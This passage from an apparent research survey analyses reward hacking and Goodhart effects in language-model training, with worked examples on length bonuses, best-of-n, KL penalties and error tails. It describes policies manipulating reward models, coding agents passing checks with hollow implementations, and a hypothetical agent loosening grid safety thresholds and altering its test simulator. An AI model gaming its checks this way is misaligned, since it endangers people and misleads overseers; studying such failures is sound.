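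Gao and colleagues expected causal failure in their experiments to look much like regressional failure, with answers that are longer but no better. For it to do harm, the extra length must make answers worse. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. It trained policies with checklists of desirable content, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers satisfied more of the items that require something to be present, but had no advantage on items that require something to be absent. Each added claim also carried some risk of being false. The evidence is correlational, but a policy could plausibly gain points for coverage while its answers became less accurate.

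Padding an answer stops increasing its reward if the grader can recognize the padding. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five language models as judges on two sets of pairs. One set paired an answer with a longer version that was mostly filler, and the other paired a comprehensive answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. A judge that used only length would prefer the longer version in both sets. Claude slightly preferred the answers without filler and chose the complete answer over the cut one 96% of the time. All five judges recognized completeness when the longer answer was more complete. This is encouraging for language models as judges, but the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to prefer the padding.

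In a follow-up post, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim argues that causal mistakes are harder to prevent than regressional and extremal ones. Limiting optimization and checking before entering unfamiliar situations should help with the latter two, but a causal mistake can begin as soon as a system starts to act. A forecast of the system's impact won't reveal the mistake if the forecast relies on the same faulty causal model. Manheim therefore expects causal mistakes to appear more in full deployment than in limited tests.

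### Someone else's use of the length bonus

Adversarial failure requires another party with aims of its own. Suppose the company's chatbot draws on web pages, and advertisers learn that its reward model favors long answers. They publish long, quotable passages that mention their products. Drafts that use those pages come out longer, so selecting for length now also selects for advertising.

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of such a case, the quantity that the exploiter changes can be uncorrelated with the exploiter's goal across all outputs but correlated with it among only the outputs that the reward selects. A test on ordinary drafts could then miss the problem.

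The other party may also be the policy. Gao and colleagues describe adversarial failure as a policy actively manipulating its reward model. They judged the models they used in 2022 too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.

Classifying a particular failure can be hard. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the four kinds to coding agents. It classifies 2,243 runs with hollow implementations, which satisfy the automatic check and do little else, as extremal failure, and tests that pass without the work that normally makes tests informative as causal failure. Its example of regressional failure is speed, which correlates with good engineering under normal effort but stops doing so under hard optimization. That sounds more like extremal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. Whether the label "regressional" suggests that a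 feature is safe under hard optimization therefore depends on which definition is in use.

### A rare answer that scores too well

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. The reference policy can write only three answers to a prompt. True quality is represented by acceptability, the probability that an answer is acceptable. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score unrelated to acceptability.

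| Answer | Probability | Acceptability | Spurious score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward correlates strongly with acceptability (0.88) on the reference policy's own answers, because nearly all of them are A or B and it ranks those correctly. Its one mistake is that it gives the highest reward to C, the worst answer.

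Under best-of-n, C wins whenever at least one of the n drafts is C, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. B wins only if every draft is B, with probability 0.49ⁿ. Otherwise A wins. The last column of the next table shows what would happen if the reward ranked the answers by acceptability alone, without the spurious score.

| n | A wins | B wins | C wins | Expected acceptability | Without the spurious score |
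|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 72.4% | 0.0% | 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 27.4% | 0.0% | 72.6% | 0.54 | 0.90 |

Four drafts, the number the company uses, is the best number here because it is enough to avoid B but rarely includes C. At n = 19 and above, users would be better off with a single unselected draft.

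Gans applies the argument to the penalized policy instead of best-of-n, and shows that its expected acceptability also falls to 0.4 as the penalty goes to zero. C scores only 0.02 points higher than A, so the policy becomes worse than the reference policy only when the penalty coefficient β is below about 0.008. Best-of-n returns C whenever it is among the samples, however small its lead.

In this example, only the verdict on the reward as a whole reverses. Removing the spurious score would have helped at every n above 1. Expected acceptability rose from 0.74 to 0.84 despite the spurious score, which was already lowering it by about 0.04 at n = 4.

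### A feature that helps and then harms

For a feature whose own contribution reverses, it is enough to add a bend to the linear case. Let f be the length of an answer, measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and let q be everything else that makes an answer good. Both follow standard normal distributions under the reference policy and are independent. True quality V and the reward U are:

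V = q + 0.3f − 0.2f²

U = q + 0.3f

Extra length improves an answer up to f = 0.75 and makes it worse after that. If drafts average 200 words with a standard deviation of 25, the best length is about 219 words, and an answer longer than about 237 words is worse than one of average length. The reward leaves out the squared term that accounts for this decline, so it keeps rising with length. This is an extremal failure of the model-insufficiency type.

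The reward is still the best linear fit to quality on the reference policy's answers, apart from a constant that doesn't affect rankings. Length correlates with quality at about 0.28, so it is weakly informative. The reward as a whole correlates with quality at 0.97.

As in the linear case, optimization with strength λ moves the average of q from 0 to λ and the average of f from 0 to 0.3λ, and keeps both standard deviations at 1. The average of f² is then (0.3λ)² + 1. Putting these into the formula for V and subtracting the starting value of −0.2 gives:

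gain in quality = 1.09λ − 0.018λ²

KL = 0.545λ²

If the designers drop the length bonus and reward q alone, the average length does not change. The gain is then λ, and the KL is 0.5λ². The break-even strength is the strength beyond which rewarding length gives worse answers than not rewarding it. To find it, the designers must choose which policy without the bonus to compare with.

One option is to keep λ the same, as a team would if it deleted the bonus and changed no other training settings. The bonus is then worth 0.09λ − 0.018λ², which peaks at λ = 2.5 and falls to zero at λ = 5 (13.6 nats).

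Another option is to compare the two policies at the same KL from the reference policy. This comparison accounts for the KL that the bonus uses, which a policy without the bonus could use to increase q. At a KL of K nats, the advantage of the bonus is about 0.062√K − 0.033K, which is +0.03 at 1 nat, zero at about 3.5 nats, and −0.13 at 10 nats.

| λ | KL in nats | Average f | Gain with the bonus | Gain without it, same λ | Gain without it, same KL |
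|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.75 | 2.61 | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| 5 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.22 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 3 | 9.10 | 10.00 | 10.44 |
| 30 | 490.5 | 9 | 16.50 | 30.00 | 31.32 |
| 40 | 872 | 12 | 14.80 | 40.00 | 41.76 |

The gains with the bonus keep rising long after it has become harmful. Total quality peaks only when λ is about 30, at roughly 500 nats, which is the hacking threshold in this example. The threshold's exact location means little, because no real set of answers follows a bell curve out to 30 standard deviations, but its distance from the break-even strength matters.

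With best-of-n, the two rewards lead to the same KL for any given n, so comparing them at the same n compares them at equal KL. With the company's four drafts, the bonus raises the quality of the chosen answer by about 0.04. It breaks even near n = 400, or 5 nats, and lowers quality by about 0.02 at n = 1,000. The break-even point is higher than 3.5 nats partly because best-of-n produces a narrower range of scores than the penalized policy at the same KL, and so fewer of the very long answers that reduce quality the most.

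### Rising quality does not vindicate the bonus

An improvement in true quality doesn't show that every part of the reward is helping. Suppose the company measures true quality throughout its training run and finds that it is still improving at 200 nats, a distance that real runs have reached. In the example, the policy has gained 14.3 points by then, but it would have gained 20 without the length bonus. The improvement comes entirely from q, and the bonus has been reducing it since about 3.5 nats.

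Common definitions of reward hacking don't capture this. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts one from earlier work, in which the proxy correlates with true reward under the reference policy, and hacking occurs when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. In the example, that happens only beyond λ ≈ 61, or about 2,000 nats. The definition is reasonable for deciding whether a training run did more harm than good. Designers can't use it to decide whether to endorse the length bonus, though, because a good enough q can make up for a bad feature until optimization is very strong.

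They need to compare the system with the same system minus the bonus. In the example, this comparison produced two answers, 3.5 nats and 13.6 nats, and neither is correct in general. A team that limits KL because it doesn't trust the reward model on unfamiliar text should compare at equal KL, while a team that will keep β fixed whatever the reward contains should compare at equal λ. At 8 nats, one team would reject the bonus and the other would keep it, though they could agree on all the facts about length and quality.

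Instead of removing the bonus, the designers could make it smaller. With a weight of c in place of 0.3, the average of f moves to cλ. Quality is highest when that average is 0.75, so the best weight is 0.75/λ, which is 0.3 at λ = 2.5, 0.15 at λ = 5 and 0.025 at λ = 30. Some positive bonus beats no bonus at every optimization strength, so stronger optimization shrinks the bonus the designers should accept but never reduces it to zero. They could also add the missing −0.2f² to the reward, if they knew about it.

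In practice, removing length from the reward will rarely leave exactly q, as it does in the example. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an evaluation of two ways to weaken the link between length and reward, one that balances the training data and one that gives length a separate network output. Both lowered the reward model's overall agreement with annotators and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators favored the longer answer. If removing length also made the reward just 5% less effective at raising q for the same KL, the break-even strength at equal KL would rise from 3.5 nats to about 16.

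## When stronger optimization reverses the verdict and when it does not

The length bonus in the last example helped at low strength and did harm at high strength, and the gold scores reported by Gao and colleagues also rose and then fell. But not every imperfect reward becomes harmful when it is optimized hard enough. A reward model that scores every answer five points too high still ranks the answers perfectly. As Wahi notes, best-of-n can't lower average quality under a constant error like this, however many drafts it uses.

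Errors in a reward do harm when they fall on answers that optimization favors. Wahi works through an example with five possible answers and two flawed rewards. One reward overrates two rare, low-quality answers. Under best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.31 to 0.68 at about eight drafts, then falls toward 0.10. The other reward overrates the most common answer, which is worthless, so quality falls from the start, reaching 0.05 with only four drafts.

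### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues study how average true quality can change as optimization gets stronger. They rank the reference policy's answers by score and consider the average quality at each rank. Under three assumptions, they prove that as optimization strengthens, average quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. First, stronger optimization must always improve the odds of a higher-scoring answer against a lower-scoring one. Second, the proportional gain in an answer's probability must grow steadily with its score. Third, true quality must stay within fixed limits, as it does when people rate answers from 1 to 5. Best-of-n and the ideal penalized policy both meet the first two assumptions.

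The theorem allows at most one turning point and doesn't require any, although the paper calls this result the inevitability of reward hacking. A corollary sorts the possible curves by how quality changes at the two ends of the ranking. If quality rises with score at both ends, optimization always helps, and if it falls at both ends, optimization always hurts. If quality rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the curve goes up and then down. The reverse pattern gives a curve that goes down and then up, which the paper calls reward grokking.

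The condition at the bottom needs correcting. It describes best-of-n as n approaches zero, where the formula would favor the lowest-scoring answers, but real selection starts from one draft. Going from one draft to two changes average quality by exactly twice the covariance between quality and rank, so the start of the curve depends on all ordinary answers and not only on the worst. Suppose quality peaks at the 10th percentile of scores and declines from there to the top. The corollary predicts a rise followed by a fall, but users would see only the fall. With that correction, the four cases are:

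| Score and quality across ordinary answers | Quality among the highest-scoring answers | Average quality under stronger optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Positively correlated | Rises with score | Improves steadily |
| Positively correlated | Falls as score rises | Rises, then falls |
| Negatively correlated | Rises with score | Falls, then rises |
| Negatively correlated | Falls as score rises | Falls from the start |

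A hacking threshold exists only when true reward rises and then falls as optimization gets stronger. A flaw in how the reward scores a small share of top answers can be enough to create one. Khalaf and colleagues built a reward that matched true quality except among the top 5% of 60,000 answers, where higher scores meant lower quality. With about 50 or more drafts, a softer selection rule that didn't always take the top-scoring draft achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n.

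A curve that falls and then rises can mislead designers in the other direction. Suppose answers in the bottom half of the ranking have a quality of 0.6, those between the 50th and 95th percentiles have 0.2, and the top 5% have 1. Average quality is 0.44 with one draft and 0.37 with four, so the company would reject the reward, even though average quality would be 0.97 with 64 drafts.

The theorem is also false for some of the bounded quality measures it covers. Suppose an answer has quality 1 if it ranks in the bottom half or between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 0 otherwise. The average quality under best-of-n is then 0.59 at n = 1, 0.37 at n = 3, 0.71 at n = 25 and 0.37 at n = 100, so it has two turning points. The proof mistakenly applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The conclusion does hold when quality itself has at most one turning point along the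 ranking, which the table also assumes.

For the penalized policy, with λ = 1/β as before, a small increase in λ changes average quality at a rate equal to the covariance between quality and score among the answers the policy currently produces. At the threshold this covariance is zero, and Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for their softer selection rule. Because the covariance depends on the current policy, the correlation a designer measures before training predicts only the effect of the first small step.

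### How often quality falls in small simulations

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for reversals in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. For each world, they drew a random true reward and mixed it with a second random reward in different proportions to make proxies of varying accuracy. They optimized each proxy at increasing strength, and the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The figure depends on their choice of worlds and strengths, and none of the worlds involved language. But the result shows that, in a broad range of cases, a flawed proxy can be optimized heavily without the true reward falling, even when nobody designed the proxy to prevent a fall.

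They explain this geometrically. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, and the possible points fill a many-sided solid. The true reward and the proxy are two directions in this space. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves the true reward too. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and can only slide along it. The direction along that face that most improves the proxy may make the true reward worse. The smaller the angle between the two rewards, the less likely this is.

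### Errors with thin and heavy tails

Whether quality falls among the highest-scoring answers depends on how those answers got their scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the score M as the sum of the goal G, which is true quality, and an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

One way to model stronger optimization is to keep only outputs that score above a cutoff m, and then raise m. Raising n in best-of-n sampling has a similar effect, because the highest-scoring of n outputs tends to come from roughly the top 1/n of all outputs.

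The results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. Under a bell curve they become rare very fast, so the distribution is called light-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. When the error has a heavier tail than the goal, an enormous score probably comes from an enormous error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define four outcomes as the cutoff rises:

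| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The goal approaches its maximum, and the score stays informative about it | Heavy-tailed goal, independent error with a thinner tail |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, but its correlation with the score among the selected outputs fades to zero | Goal and error both follow bell curves |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Goal with an upper limit, independent heavy-tailed error |
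| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when the goal is lowest |

In the benign case, they assume that G and ξ jointly follow a bell curve and that G varies more than ξ. For a high cutoff:

E[G | M > m] ≈ m · [Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)] / [Var(G) + Var(ξ) + 2·Cov(G, ξ)]

If the goal and the error are independent, the fraction reduces to the one Gao and colleagues derived for the share of true quality in each point of score. With a goal variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, it is 0.8. A covariance of +0.4 lowers it to 0.68, because outputs that are already good get scores that are too high. A covariance of −0.4 raises it to 1.33, so the goal improves by more than the score does. The cutoff doesn't appear in the fraction, so stronger optimization never reverses the verdict here.

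A heavy-tailed error can reverse the verdict even when it is independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an independent error that follows a power law. As the cutoff rises, the expected goal first climbs, then falls back to the average it had before any selection. Outputs can clear a very high cutoff only with a huge error, which is as likely for bad outputs as for good ones, so those that pass are of average quality. The 2024 paper calls this a strong Goodhart effect because raising the cutoff past the peak is harmful. Under the 2025 definitions the effect is weak, since the expected goal never drops to its minimum.

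The 2024 paper derives a rule of thumb from this case for how selective one can be. If score and goal correlate at 0.9, keeping fewer than about 48% of outputs can be counterproductive, and choosing the best of four drafts is slightly more selective than that. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14%. To keep only the top 1%, one would want a correlation of roughly 0.99995. These figures apply to power-law errors and would be far stricter than necessary for bell-curve errors, but a designer can't tell from the correlation alone which kind is present.

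Things get worse when bad outputs attract the largest errors. In the example that Majka and El-Mhamdi use for the strong case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. For high cutoffs:

E[G | M > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1)

Here η is the smallest possible error, and a larger b means a thinner tail. With η = 1 and b = 3, selecting outputs that score above 30 cuts the expected goal from 1 to about 0.001. Oddly, a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster in this example, because of how the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case in which the goal falls without limit even though the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality. Measuring the average size of the reward model's errors wouldn't have predicted that fall.

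Thin tails aren't enough for safety either. In the length example, the reward exceeds true quality by 0.2f², where f is the standardized length. Both this error and quality have thin tails, yet quality falls without limit as optimization gets stronger, because the reward favors length and the error grows with length. Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize their results by saying that dependence between goal and error doesn't change the outcome when both have thin tails, but their proof covers only the case where the two are jointly normal.

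### Why a KL penalty may not contain a heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a penalty on KL divergence can fail to keep the policy away from outputs with absurd scores when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Their construction leaves the policy almost unchanged but makes one very rare kind of answer slightly more likely.

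Suppose that some answers score around t, and that the policy starts to write them in 10/t of cases. This adds about 10 points to the average score whatever t is. The KL cost depends on how rare the answers were originally:

| Score t | New share of answers | KL in nats if the original share was 1/t² | KL in nats if the original share was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
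| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavier tail, adding the same 10 points to the average reward takes less KL divergence as the scores become more extreme. A policy can thus reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can't be noticeably better than the reference policy, because it has changed so little. Kwa and colleagues call this complete failure to improve catastrophic Goodhart, and they leave open how bad the rare, extreme-scoring answers are.

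Such a policy would behave normally nearly all the time, so sampling its outputs might not expose it. A commenter on an earlier forum post about the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that scores large enough to reshape a policy would stand out during training. The post's author accepted this and revised a claim that detection was impossible to say that it was difficult.

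The theorem also does not predict that training will find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow, in which case quality might improve too. They also prove that if quality has no upper limit, and quality and error are independent and light-tailed, then average quality under the best penalized policy grows without limit as the penalty shrinks. They concede that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

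To see which kind of tail real reward models have, they examined two, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text roughly followed a bell curve, as did the larger model's scores on text from a chatbot. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. If a policy used the best text they found in 1% of its answers, it would move 13.35 nats from the chatbot and gain only about 0.02 points. These models are small and old, but the result suggests that the catastrophic case isn't typical of rewards learned from human comparisons. According to the forum post, tails are probably heavier where rewards measure outcomes in the world, such as an agent's wealth.

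Designers can rule out this failure by capping the reward. The post also suggests limiting how much more likely any action may become. An ordinary reversal can still happen with a capped reward, as it did in Gans's three-answer example, where every score lay between 0 and 1.

### Hackable by which policies?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a stronger guarantee, that increasing proxy reward should never decrease true reward. They call a proxy hackable on a given set of policies if the set contains two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. The same proxy can therefore be hackable on one set and not on another.

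Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, because a plan that scores higher on the proxy never cleans fewer rooms. If the proxy also ignores the bedroom, cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

There are only eight of these plans, and none involves randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all policies, including random ones, every proxy is hackable unless it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem.

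The condition is this strict because it also covers policies that mix behaviors. Suppose three answers have true qualities of 0, 0.6 and 1, and a reward model scores them 0, 0.4 and 1. It ranks the answers correctly. But a policy that always writes the middle answer has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.4, while a policy that picks the worst or the best answer with equal probability averages 0.5 on both. The second policy has the higher score but the lower quality, so the reward is hackable. Even so, best-of-n with this reward can only improve quality, and the same is true of the penalized policy when it starts from any fixed mix of the three answers. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking.

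For a finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxy always exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies don't all behave identically. A company's reward model may still be hackable. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, the optimized one and the reference policy. Gans's reward passes that test for best-of-4, since quality and score are both higher than with a single draft, but it fails when best-of-64 is added to the set.

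To judge whether a reward is hackable, a designer therefore has to specify which policies could be used. If any policy could be, almost every reward other than the true one counts as hackable. The same theorem is little help in judging a single feature, because removing a bad length bonus from an otherwise imperfect reward leaves it just as hackable by this definition, even if every answer users receive gets better.

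### A proxy that helps a limited agent and ruins a capable one

Which policies an agent can reach also depends on its capabilities. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. An incompetent agent can hardly get a change accepted. A very capable one could reduce the outage count by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

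They first show how much information a reward would need to contain to be safe for an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes the reward. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes needed in case the agent can't bring that one about. They argue that this amount would be prohibitive for a system like the coding agent. The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. That is hard to accept for reward models, which are useful only because they generalize. An extension allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but still none between groups.

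Much less information is enough when optimization is limited. The agent starts from policies chosen without knowledge of the environment or the designer's goals, then optimizes the proxy under the usual KL penalty, with λ again setting the strength of optimization. For any positive amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount improves on the starting policies at some positive λ. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' law, and its only condition is that the starting policies are not always equally good. At very small λ, even a slight positive correlation between proxy and true reward produces a gain.

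The law guarantees that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist, but it doesn't provide a way to find them or predict the size of the gain. The paper also describes the limit on KL as a limit on capability, but a designer can hold λ fixed while the underlying model improves. If the better model can alter the simulator, its ordinary behavior may already include actions that the older model could not take, so a λ that was safe for the older model may not be safe for the new one.

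### What a designer would have to know about one feature

For a single feature, the useful quantity is again a covariance. Suppose the reward gives a feature f the weight c. Under the ideal penalized policy, a small increase in c changes average quality at this rate:

λ · Cov(quality, f)

The covariance is over the answers the policy writes at that weight. In the length example it is 0.3 − 0.4 × (the average of f), so it turns negative when that average passes 0.75, the point where extra length stops helping. To compare the whole bonus with no bonus at the same λ, a designer would need this covariance at every weight from zero to c.

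Before training, the company can estimate the covariance for the reference policy's answers by having people judge enough of them. It can also calculate the most that length could add to a score, which is 3 points if answers are limited to 3,000 words and each hundred words adds 0.1 points. The length bonus therefore can't produce the unlimited scores that defeat a KL penalty.

A developer will rarely know how quality depends on length among answers far longer than those the reference policy writes, because few such answers exist to judge. The developer also usually won't know whether training will lengthen answers by adding substance or padding. And it can't safely assume that the reward model's error is independent of quality, since padding raises the score while making the answer worse.

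*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can write down the true goal for a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can know the tail of the error, and that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default. It therefore calls for a limit on optimization. The theorems don't support the claim about the default, because they show what follows from each kind of tail but not how common each kind is. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to have thin tails.

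The paper's claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is better supported. In the length example, the quality gain at 10 nats is only about 7% smaller than it would be if extra length never stopped helping, which gives little indication that quality will peak near 500 nats.

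## Features that training amplified from harmless to unwanted

In late 2025, OpenAI's language models began putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to one of the rewards used in training. The company writes that a single "little goblin" in an answer "could be harmless, even charming", but by the following spring the creatures appeared so often that OpenAI was instructing one of its models to leave them out.

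### How the goblins multiplied

Users had complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar in conversation, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those to be counted too. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the release and "gremlin" 52% more common, which didn't seem especially alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose, whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in its responses as in the rest.

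OpenAI then compared answers with and without creature words that its models had written for the same tasks during reinforcement learning. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The answers could also differ in other ways, so those with goblins may have been more playful in ways the reward was supposed to favor. Either way, training on that reward would make goblins more common.

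OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI attributes this partly to a feedback loop. The reward favors playful answers, some of which contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of the model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example text, and this strengthens the habit. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins. Investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

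In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and although it never launched with a Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. If a reference policy already writes about goblins, those goblins would not register as a change in the KL divergence from that policy.

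The objection to goblins also differs from the objection to long answers. A 1,500-word answer can be too long by itself, but a goblin is still charming to someone who hasn't seen many others. Comparing two answers side by side can't reveal this problem, and neither can averaging scores given to answers one at a time. The theorems about rising and falling quality all use such averages, so they don't cover a feature that becomes unwanted only because it appears in so many answers.

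The goblin case shows that a reward can amplify a quirk well beyond the setting in which developers applied it, and that people's opinion of the quirk can change as it spreads. It can't show how hard the reward was being optimized when their opinion changed, because nobody varied the optimization under controlled conditions, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed in many other ways. OpenAI also reports no measure of quality, so the evidence that goblins became a problem is mainly that users and employees kept remarking on them.

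### Length under light and heavy optimization

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared answer lengths in 7-billion-parameter language models trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using KL penalty coefficients of 0.04 and 0.12. On general questions, answers averaged 100 tokens before training, 230 after training with the weaker penalty and 120 with the stronger one. The corresponding averages were 203, 257 and 250 on technical questions, and 59, 94 and 97 in conversations. Tripling the penalty therefore limited the growth in length substantially only on general questions.

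Language models that imitate human annotators then compared the answers. The more strongly penalized policies won 43 to 45% of comparisons with the less penalized ones, so within this range the judges tended to prefer answers from harder optimization. Singhal and colleagues warn that these judges may themselves favor longer answers.

They also checked how much of the rise in reward came from length by comparing answers from before and after training within bands of 20 tokens. On general questions with the weaker penalty, only 2% of the gain remained within the bands, and the other 98% came from moving to longer answers. With the stronger penalty, 15% remained. In conversations, 27% remained under the weaker penalty and 19% under the stronger, so harder optimization didn't consistently mean more reliance on length.

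A second experiment comes closer to testing a single feature, because it replaced the reward model with a formula that depends on nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The table gives the average length in tokens and the share of comparisons won against the starting policy. For the "longest of 8" column, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest. This is best-of-n with length as the reward, and it moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most 1.2 nats.

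| Setting | Starting policy | Longest of 8 | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 100 | 141, 48% | 118, 56% | 167, 53% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 249, 57% | 252, 59% | 248, 58% |
| Conversations | 59 | 117, 52% | 98, 64% | 163, 51% |

Length alone can't explain why the feature in the last row seems to help and then stop helping, because the answers that won 64% of comparisons were shorter than those that won 52%. The run without a penalty also averaged 163 tokens, overshooting the 120 that its reward favored most, so it's hard to describe that run as maximizing the reward more thoroughly. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive text and so pushes the policy to lengthen its answers with description. If so, the effect of rewarding length depended largely on what the policy added to make its answers longer.

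*RL in Name Only?* (2025) shows that GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, can lengthen answers even when the reward doesn't depend on length. This complicates such studies, because researchers who see only that answers grew longer might wrongly blame the reward model. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then spreads the advantage evenly over the answer's tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 per token if it has 1,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

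*Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer answers accumulate more KL divergence. A policy that differs from its reference by 0.01 nats per token is 2 nats away on 200-token answers and 10 nats away on 1,000-token answers. A graph of length against KL would therefore rise partly because KL itself grows with length.

Current reward models may not push policies toward longer answers. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words, wordier correct ones of about 480 words and incorrect ones of about 180. The oldest model did no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length, but it usually scored a wordy correct answer above an incorrect one. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one. All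 five also penalized expressions of uncertainty. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with one, so training a policy on these scores would favor confident-sounding answers.

The evidence on formatting is more about which formats reward models score highly than about how policies behave when optimized at different strengths. Wang and colleagues, who found the triple-space bias in Skywork-V2-8B, also tested seven kinds of formatting. On 512 varied prompts, only bold text raised the score. On 64 requests for how-to guides, lists also raised it strongly. The team found this roughly consistent with earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, whose reward model heavily favored bold text and disfavored emojis and exclamations. A policy trained mostly on how-to requests would therefore have an incentive to write lists, and a test on varied prompts would miss that incentive.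 These measurements don't show whether the policy would also use lists where they get in the way.

### A legal model that stopped answering

*Better Call Reward* tracked three surface features throughout a training run. Its reward was a weighted sum of citations (weight 1.0), legal vocabulary (0.7) and length (0.3), each measured in standard deviations from the untrained model's average and capped at three. The true reward stayed near zero as the reward score climbed, so the training seemed useless rather than harmful.

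The accuracy figures are much worse, falling from 50.0% to 7.2% on 320 yes-or-no questions, because the share of responses containing a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. True reward was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so guessing at random and never answering both average zero. The policy went from close to random guessing to close to never answering.

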